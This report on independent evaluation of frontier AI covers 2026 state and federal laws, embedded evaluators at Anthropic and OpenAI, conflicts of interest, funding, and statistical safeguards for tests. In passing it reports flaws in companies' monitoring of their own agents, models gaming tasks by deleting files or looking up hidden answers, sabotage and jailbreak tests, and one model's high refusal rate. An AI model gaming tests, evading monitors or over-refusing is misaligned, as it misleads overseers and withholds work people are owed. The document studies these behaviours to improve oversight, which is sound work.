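A company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through a full risk assessment. To show this, the company must provide evidence that includes the new model scoring no higher than the assessed one on quick benchmarks. The company can run those benchmarks itself, so how skilled it is at drawing out the model's capabilities, and how hard it tries, can affect whether an outsider ever tests the model.

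A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply quite often, since four leading companies relied on the same security tester. But without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could delay a release indefinitely.

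### California's designated testers

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, criteria and suspension procedures, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for IVOs to obtain their designation.

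An applicant for IVO designation has to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The IVO therefore picks or writes its own tests and runs them, and the agency sees the methods before it grants the designation. Each year after that, the IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to what it said in its application. The law doesn't require it to report the results of individual assessments.

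A developer doesn't have to hire an IVO, but one that does may get some help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by its AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An earlier version offered much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification by a private body would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to disprove. Removing that presumption gives companies less reason to volunteer, but it also stops lenient testers from selling protection from lawsuits. The chance to sell that protection would have given testers a worse version of the incentive that Gujarat's auditors had.

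Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a state commission to develop standards for assessing models, which would have given a public body part of the design work while private auditors ran the assessments. This is the closest California came to separating the design of assessments from running them.

The definition of an audit also became narrower. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a "covered audit" in an earlier version of the bill could be an assessment of a model against an advanced safety standard. In the enacted law, it is only a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under another clause, an IVO doesn't have to perform compliance audits, so an organisation that only tests models can presumably still apply.

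AB 1405, signed the same day, applies this narrower definition to the auditing profession. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A registered auditor must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid, and keep its evidence for ten years. Its report must state what it couldn't assess and where it lacked access (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). The report goes to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

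### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state sets the standards for risk and harm, and the IVOs assess AI systems against them. Companies take part voluntarily and can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. Even with a standard for acceptable risk, somebody still has to decide which tasks to set, how to prompt the system and how to score its answers.

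The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further, but it had not become law by October. It would require very large developers to have an IVO licensed through the US Department of Commerce verify every six months that they are reducing catastrophic risks. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. If CAISI specified the tasks and scoring rules, the government would design the tests and the IVO, a private body, would run them. If CAISI set only general principles, the IVO would do most of the design and testing.

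A draft of another federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have CAISI-licensed IVOs assess advanced models every six months. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. An evaluator's accountability for a careless test would therefore depend on whether CAISI was willing to revoke its licence.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, on a scale that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The threshold is so high that a disagreement about elicitation could determine whether the government can act.

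President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so no agency could fine a company for breaking it, although the company's board could still demand answers from the auditor and the public could criticise the company. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, and warn that it could reduce the value of independent verification.

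### Rules about who did what

AB 1405 comes closest to separating the roles by law. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any process or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company under audit. A firm that wrote or ran a hacking test for an AI company couldn't later audit whether that company's testing complied with state law.

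The same firm could still write a hacking test and run it on the company's model, because it would be judging the model rather than its own work. The rule separates the auditor from the people who designed and ran the test, but lets the same people do both. The industrial safety standard divides the work in much the same way. Accountancy firms can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

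Some laws also require companies to disclose the role of outside evaluators. In Illinois, the report a large developer publishes with a new model must state to what extent third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 has a similar requirement. Under the EU's Code, a company must tell the Commission why it chose its outside evaluators, or why it had none, and provide any of their reports that are available.

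A company can meet these requirements without revealing who designed a test and who ran it. When Anthropic ran Berkeley's CyberGym on its own model, outsiders had written the tasks, but a report could truthfully list no third-party evaluator and leave that out. In the tests that reached real companies, Anthropic could truthfully have reported Irregular's involvement without saying whether it or Irregular controlled the network. A short list of who wrote the tasks, built the harness, ran the model and scored the answers would be more useful and would take almost no effort to compile.

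### Whether the rules are arriving too early

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but think that "momentum is outpacing design". States are preparing to designate testers, but the criteria and institutions for certifying them don't exist yet, and even a competent tester may use a method that can't support the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues also object to the focus on catastrophic risks from a few companies' models. A model that is harmless for drafting emails may need independent checks if an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

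Under their proposal, the IVO would record its question, its methods, the evidence it needs and the version of the system before each test. It would document any later change and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones, much as drug companies must do in their trials. A company could object to a request for information, but an arbitrator would make a binding decision. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company couldn't pass by withholding data. The body that designates IVOs would inspect a random sample of their work and could make them redo an unsupported analysis at their own expense.

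These rules would limit what a team can change after it sees a score, which California's laws barely address. A standards body would set minimum requirements and approve methods, but the IVO would still both choose its methods for each assessment and carry them out.

The plan would also be slow to set up and perhaps to use. It needs an oversight body, an arbitrator, certifiers of individual evaluators, institutions that validate methods and an administrator for the money, and most of these don't exist or have no such mandate. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how their system would fit into the two or three days that a tester such as Irregular usually has before a release. They also have a stake in the plan, since they work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, and extending IVOs to ordinary businesses, as they want to do, would create more work for evaluators.

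Speed is one of the main arguments for relying on private bodies, although Stein and colleagues had no measurements to support it. Under SB 813, an IVO that finds a benchmark too easy can replace it and tell the state in its next annual report. The requirements for encryption modules change much more slowly. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that supporters also present SB 813 as a way to build a supply of qualified evaluators.

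The argument about speed is a good reason to let testers change their methods between models, but not halfway through a test. SB 813 doesn't distinguish between the two because it doesn't require a plan to be recorded before each assessment. The agency could add that requirement to its criteria before 2028 without giving up the flexibility that supporters value.

The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. Kalkar and colleagues make much the same observation, but they want the state to start with what it can check now, such as expertise, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, and to require validated methods as they become available. That seems better than waiting, because companies are already hiring evaluators without any of those checks.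 But until the state requires validated methods, a designation would show that a tester is qualified and well organised while providing much less evidence that its tests work.

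## Can evaluators who depend on AI companies be independent?

An evaluator can depend on AI companies even if it doesn't charge them. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for evaluating companies' models. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they bill customers for. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

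An evaluator paid by an AI company wants to be hired again, as Enron's auditor did. Its staff may hope to work for the company one day, and its donors may own shares in it. The company usually has a say in what the evaluator publishes. Kalkar and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies control the terms whether they pay evaluators or invite them to work unpaid. Payment creates a conflict of interest, and unpaid evaluators may still face limits on what they can report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the relationship a "lopsided power dynamic".

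### How a finding softens without an instruction

A company can get a kinder report without asking for one. An evaluator makes many small decisions in which either answer is defensible, such as whether to call a result "concerning" or "worth monitoring", or whether to spend the last three days investigating a weak sign of trouble. If a slight worry about being invited back leads the evaluator to make most of those decisions in the company's favor, the report will be milder, even though the evaluator can truthfully say that nobody interfered.

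Selection can have the same effect even if no evaluator is afraid. Suppose a company starts with five strict evaluators and five lenient ones. After each round, it invites back each lenient evaluator with 90% probability and each strict one with 60% probability, perhaps because strict evaluators take up more staff time. After three rounds, about one strict evaluator and between three and four lenient ones remain on average, although nobody has changed a finding.

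There is little direct evidence of how often either happens in AI, and one prominent case points the other way. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, METR began an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, so it evidently kept its access despite the criticism. But METR is well known, and Anthropic would have found it hard to drop METR quietly. A smaller evaluator might reasonably expect worse treatment.

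### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, chaired by a staff member at the evaluator Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. METR's staff contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency.

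AEF-1 has evaluators fill in a checklist for each evaluation. It requires that the company under test did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any relevant potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators also report whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. AEF-1 thus rules out control by the tested company, but if a competitor holds a stake in the evaluator, it requires only that the evaluator disclose it. Disclosure lets readers discount a report but does not make the evaluator more independent.

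On 18 September 2026, the Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that companies embed, such as METR and Transluce. They set five conditions:

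1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them reveal where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
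4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance by suing, and evaluators can count on funding even after such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of such terms and lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early users. It is stricter than AEF-1 on at least one point, because it objects to ownership by any leading AI company, even a competitor of the one being tested. Its fourth condition addresses the fear of losing access, but neither document can force a company to invite a critic back.

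### What the companies promised and what followed

Six days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a pilot at Anthropic that March. The table lists that pilot and the main engagements since.

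| Evaluator and company | When | Subject | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026, one person for three weeks | Part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | A report with redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August, one person each | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | A broad summary |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days in July and August | The Hugging Face attack | The evaluators' findings |
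| METR at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A report without most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced 16 November | Mostly alignment and safeguards | Reports to come |

OpenAI received the full 61-page report on the review of its monitoring system. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary and allowed OpenAI to redact sensitive information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Both organisations expect more openness next time.

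The terms of the study of Anthropic's research were better for readers in one respect, because METR could tell them how much was missing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR admits the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Readers can't assess the conclusion for themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out.

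The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR may have been entirely free to reach its own conclusions, even though nobody outside could check whether those conclusions were right.

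It is also unclear whether the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. Rapid acceleration worries people concerned about safety, but it may have appealed to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

McCandlish described the study as separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised, and didn't say who the evaluators would be. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has since worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Having Accenture's evaluators work inside Anthropic could conflict with the letter's condition about other significant business.

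Under OpenAI's programme, six people from Apollo Research will work within the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Assessors approached by anyone else at OpenAI must involve the company before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

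Apollo's terms for publication are more balanced. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't redact material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

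thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks that the access falls well short of an employee's. He adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run it sets its own priorities, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.

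OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are weaker than what Altman promised, so OpenAI could meet them without keeping his promise.

OpenAI staff may also be wary of talking. thezvi writes that the company had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. All three think OpenAI is retreating from that promise.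 They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their claim about access.

### What working inside makes possible

Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks are nearly impossible to judge from outside a company, because they depend on how it uses and supervises its own models. In the pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an internal agent's activity, so the system was much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy of the system built for an outside tester might not have contained the flaw.

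Embedding evaluators in a company can also protect secrets better than remote testing does. A remote evaluator needs credentials that thieves could steal, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI worked under escort, on company devices that never left the building. The drawback is that the evidence also stays there, and the company controls the only copy.

Other industries impose a cooling-off period on inspectors who change jobs. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for embedded evaluators too, but mainly to stop them from carrying one AI company's secrets to another. A rule written for that purpose might still let an evaluator join the company she has just assessed, the move that threatens independence. A rule covering both moves would serve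 the public better, but it would make recruiting harder in a field that already has few qualified people.

They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious concerns that a company leaves unresolved would go to its board and, as the system matures, to a government body. But one option they list for easing companies' worries about reputation is an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before the findings are published. A company could then let the public see only the evaluations with good results, as others did with private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena.

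The reason for such concessions is that embedding is voluntary. A company that invites evaluators in risks embarrassment and legal trouble that it would avoid by refusing them. Evaluators' records can also end up in court. A US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators who demand more freedom give a company more reason to keep them out.

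### Ties that the rules miss

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that better terms would make these evaluators independent. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent, even if each of them were honest.

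Bak-Coleman expected supporters to answer that some donors had moved their shares into charitable funds and that former AI company employees had sold theirs. He replies that the problem is structural, because the public has to be able to trust an evaluator without examining each person's finances. In response, people involved in the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard, which he then searched for gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

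The clearest gap in the AEF-1 checklist is that its employment question covers only simultaneous jobs, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" the week after leaving the company or while discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR was later credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. In METR's study of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

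AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover both cases, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. METR seems to have disclosed the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's own report. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less, which is broader than the question on the checklist. So AEF-1 was weaker than METR's own practice in that case, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have left the talks out.

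A stake held by a competitor of the company being assessed can also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that its founders value their independence, but Goodfire is assessing a company that has shown interest in buying it.

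Personal ties and donors are harder to regulate. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. AEF-1 appears to address shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but the example involves a sibling, a donor, a job offer and the hope of another invitation. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of them. Here too, the general duty might cover them, if the evaluator chose to apply it.

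Bak-Coleman's real cases show ties between evaluators and companies, but not that a tie changed a result. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. A donor who owns stock in AI companies benefits from reassuring findings, while a charity that funds work on catastrophic risk may be more interested in alarming ones. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by ideology as well as by industry. But Bak-Coleman can show that the checklist is too narrow without proving bias. Adding questions about the past four years, job talks and donors' holdings would take evaluators very little effort.

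### Who could pay instead

Better disclosure would still leave evaluators needing money from somebody.

| Who pays | Main advantage | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested company | Money grows with the industry | The evaluator wants repeat business |
| Charities and donors | The company pays no fee | Unpredictable funding, and donors may have stakes |
| Government | No commercial tie to the company | Cost to taxpayers and exposure to politics |
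| A levy on companies, distributed by a separate body | No company can reward or punish its own evaluator | Somebody must run the fund fairly |

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a version of the levy in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They considered donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large evaluation industry, so they wanted the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would bring them together and put in the first money. The fund could start quickly because it doesn't need a new law. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the tested companies would be choosing their testers collectively instead of one by one.

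Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the company that pays from the organisation that evaluates it, without burdening taxpayers. They treat collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate tasks, and would place a funding intermediary between the companies and the evaluators. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat experiment, where plants had no say in who audited them.

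A levy seems the best of the four for evaluations that companies must undergo, provided that neither the companies nor their industry body runs it. It would help much less with the problems METR has met. METR took no fee from Anthropic, yet Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. Changing who pays would not have changed that, because METR was there by invitation. A legal right of access, like the one the European Commission now has, removes the need for an invitation, but it would have to come with limits on redaction.

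### When the evaluator helps build the company's tests

Outside evaluators have usually brought their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams that "apply their own methods". These teams design and run their tests but have no part in the company's own testing. An evaluator who works alongside the company's staff can easily become involved in that testing, because the people who find a weakness in a test are the obvious people to ask for a better one.

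Two of OpenAI's four projects come close to this. Transluce is reviewing the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this review in early 2027 with an assessment that lasts about eight weeks and gives Transluce deeper access to the same tests. If Transluce suggests new tasks or scoring rules and OpenAI adopts them, the second assessment will partly judge Transluce's own work.

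Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make the models safer. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. If Goodfire later declared a model safe, it would be vouching for improvements it had helped make. California's AB 1405 wouldn't prevent that, because its rule against auditing one's own work doesn't cover evaluating a model.

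METR's work on OpenAI's monitoring carries less of this risk. METR and Redwood reported weaknesses, OpenAI repaired them, and the evaluators said they hadn't verified the repairs. If METR returns for the broader review it has discussed with OpenAI, it can try to break those repairs without having a design of its own to defend. That would change if OpenAI asked METR to write the repairs or the test that decides whether they work.

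## What helps when one team must both design and run a test?

AI companies were still doing much of their own safety testing in November 2026, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The outside evaluators they invite often both write and run their tests. Six safeguards can provide some of what a separate runner would.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
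| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the scoring rule and exclusions before the run | Later changes that favour the score somebody hoped for | A bad rule | It can block elicitation the model needs |
| Keep the scored tasks secret | Memorised answers, and settings that suit only familiar tasks | Faulty tasks | Somebody has to keep writing new ones |
| Release the harness and transcripts | Broken tools, cheating, wrongly scored attempts | Runs the team never published | Models can learn the tasks |
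| Have outsiders review the test | Loopholes and wrong answer keys | Mistakes in the run | Experts' time |
| Have a second team repeat the run | Results that depend on one team's set-up | Faults in the test that affect both teams | Time, money and model access |
| Publish who did each step | Jobs that nobody took on | False statements | Some paperwork |

### Before the run

Before it runs the test, the team writes down how it will score an attempt, when it may drop a task, how many attempts the model gets and which run counts. It then gives a dated copy to someone outside, much as drug companies register a trial. The team can still drop a task later, but outsiders can check whether the written rules allowed it.

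A scoring rule set before a test can still be flawed. The debugging task that rewarded an AI system for deleting a file would have had the same loophole even if its designers had registered the rule a year earlier.

Fixing too many choices in advance is risky in a test for dangerous abilities. A team that had committed to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness would have reported 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and missed the 38.3% it scored with a different setup. It's safer to commit to a procedure for choosing settings. The team might allow itself to try ten prompts and two memory settings on 30 practice tasks, then run the best combination once on the scored tasks. If it later finds a serious fault in the harness, it can repair the fault, rerun every task, and publish both scores.

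One team member can write the scored tasks and hide them from another, who tunes the harness on practice tasks. Hiding them from the model's developer is harder. A team that tests a model over the internet sends every task to the developer's servers, so it needs either a promise that the developer won't keep the tasks or new tasks for the next model.

### Opening the harness and the logs

Other people can check a harness more easily if they already use the same software. In May 2024, UK AISI released *Inspect*, a free framework for building and running evaluations, with ready-made parts for prompts, tools, long conversations and grading by another model. Each run produces a log, which holds the full configuration, every input and output, and every score, according to an unofficial guide, *inspect ai*. An outsider who has the log can look for a crashed tool or a wrongly graded answer without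 rerunning the evaluation.

METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and, in a comment that UK AISI published, calls it "absolutely central" to its evaluations. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-to-run versions of many published benchmarks. UK AISI presented the collection as a first step towards shared standards of measurement. Anyone who finds a fault in one of these versions can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers use the logs to judge how serious the fault is, as Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* explains. People who only run a benchmark can therefore get its code corrected, although the maintainers accept code changes only from contributors they have approved.

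When two teams share software, their scores may agree because of a bug. For example, if both use the same Inspect Evals version of a benchmark, an error in its scoring program affects both results.

Logs can't show whether settings that nobody tried would have worked better. Full transcripts also reveal the tasks, so a team may prefer to show the transcripts to a few reviewers now and publish them when it retires the test.

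### Reviewing the test itself

Reviewers can solve a sample of tasks by hand, submit correct answers in unusual forms, and try to earn points without doing the work. A reviewer who submitted a correct fix with a different function name would have exposed the `get_annotation` fault in SWE-bench Verified. Reviews are most useful before anyone relies on the scores, but they can miss faults. Three engineers reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task before its release, and the `get_annotation` fault remained.

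A reviewer can also examine the argument from the scores to a conclusion. When Anthropic concluded in 2025 that its released models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions, it published two reviews of the argument, one by its own staff and one by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests will look more directly at the tests, but its findings were not yet available when ITPro described the plan in November 2026.

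### When a second team gets a different score

Suppose two teams run the same 200 hacking tasks on the same model. The first team's score is 62% (124 tasks) and the second team's is 54% (108 tasks).

If each team had drawn its own random sample of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200), or 4.9 percentage points. The 8-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

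But the teams ran the same tasks, so they can compare their results task by task.

| | Second team passed | Second team failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First team passed | 98 | 26 |
| First team failed | 10 | 66 |

The 164 tasks on which the teams agree don't contribute to the gap. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of the 36 disagreements would be a coin toss. The first team would win about 18 of them, with a standard deviation of √36 ÷ 2, or 3. It won 26, which is 8 more than expected, or about 2.7 standard deviations. Luck would produce a split this lopsided only about one time in a hundred. The earlier calculation was too cautious because it counted variation in task difficulty as luck, even though both teams faced the same tasks.

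The coin-toss calculation assumes the disagreements are independent. If ten tasks relied on one server that went down, the figure of 2.7 overstates the evidence. NIST has tried a more general statistical method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

So the two runs probably differ by more than luck, but the calculation can't show which is right. At least two explanations could fit the table equally well. The model may have looked up hidden answers on 15 of the 26 tasks it passed only in the first team's run, which the transcripts would reveal. Counting those as failures would lower the first team's score to 54.5%, close to the second team's. Or a broken file tool may have stopped the model on 14 of the same 26 tasks in the second team's run. If the model would otherwise have passed them,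 the second team's score should have been 61%.

The comparison lets the teams start with 72 transcripts, two for each disagreement, instead of reading all 400. They should also read some from the 98 tasks that both passed, because a loophole in a task could have worked for both teams.

Finding the cause gets harder as tests get more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds "a lot more sources of variance".

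Repeating a run with different rules can expose a weakness in the test. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, which hid the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored the designer's advice.

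A full repeat costs roughly as much as the original run, and the second team needs access to a model that may be days from release. Repeating a random fifth of the tasks costs less but would usually miss a difference like the one above. Among 40 tasks, the teams would disagree on about seven, perhaps five in one direction and two in the other, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time.

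### Swapping models with a rival

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed tests and ran them on the other's models, so neither company was grading only its own models. The tests looked for harmful tendencies, such as helping a user plan a crime or flattering a user who has delusions. All the models were already public, and each company relaxed some of its filters for the other.

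Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI (2025) found that Claude followed its instructions well when users tried to override them, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts.

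OpenAI also corrected an impression that favoured its own models. In one test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help, an automated grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and attributed most of the gap to the grader. For example, when a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen them, and the grader counted that as a failure. The check is a good sign, because a company has little commercial reason to look for mistakes in a rival's low score.

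Anthropic used Claude to score many of the conversations, which could have favoured its own models. It reduced the risk by hiding which model had produced each conversation, although models occasionally identified themselves.

The harness, which Anthropic had built for Claude, was a bigger problem. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's in a test of secret sabotage, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to a harness that discarded the models' private reasoning between turns.

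A test that a developer builds using its own models can also favour another developer's models. OpenAI's testers developed one set of trick conversations by attacking particular models, then replayed them to Claude. OpenAI wasn't surprised that Claude did well, because the conversations targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models.

The swap removed the conflict of interest in a company grading its own model, but it gave each company a stake in how its rival looked. Each company also chose which tests to run, and published its own models' results alongside the other's. Neither claimed the comparison was precise. Both published findings that favoured their rival, though they might have been less generous if a new product's release had depended on the results.

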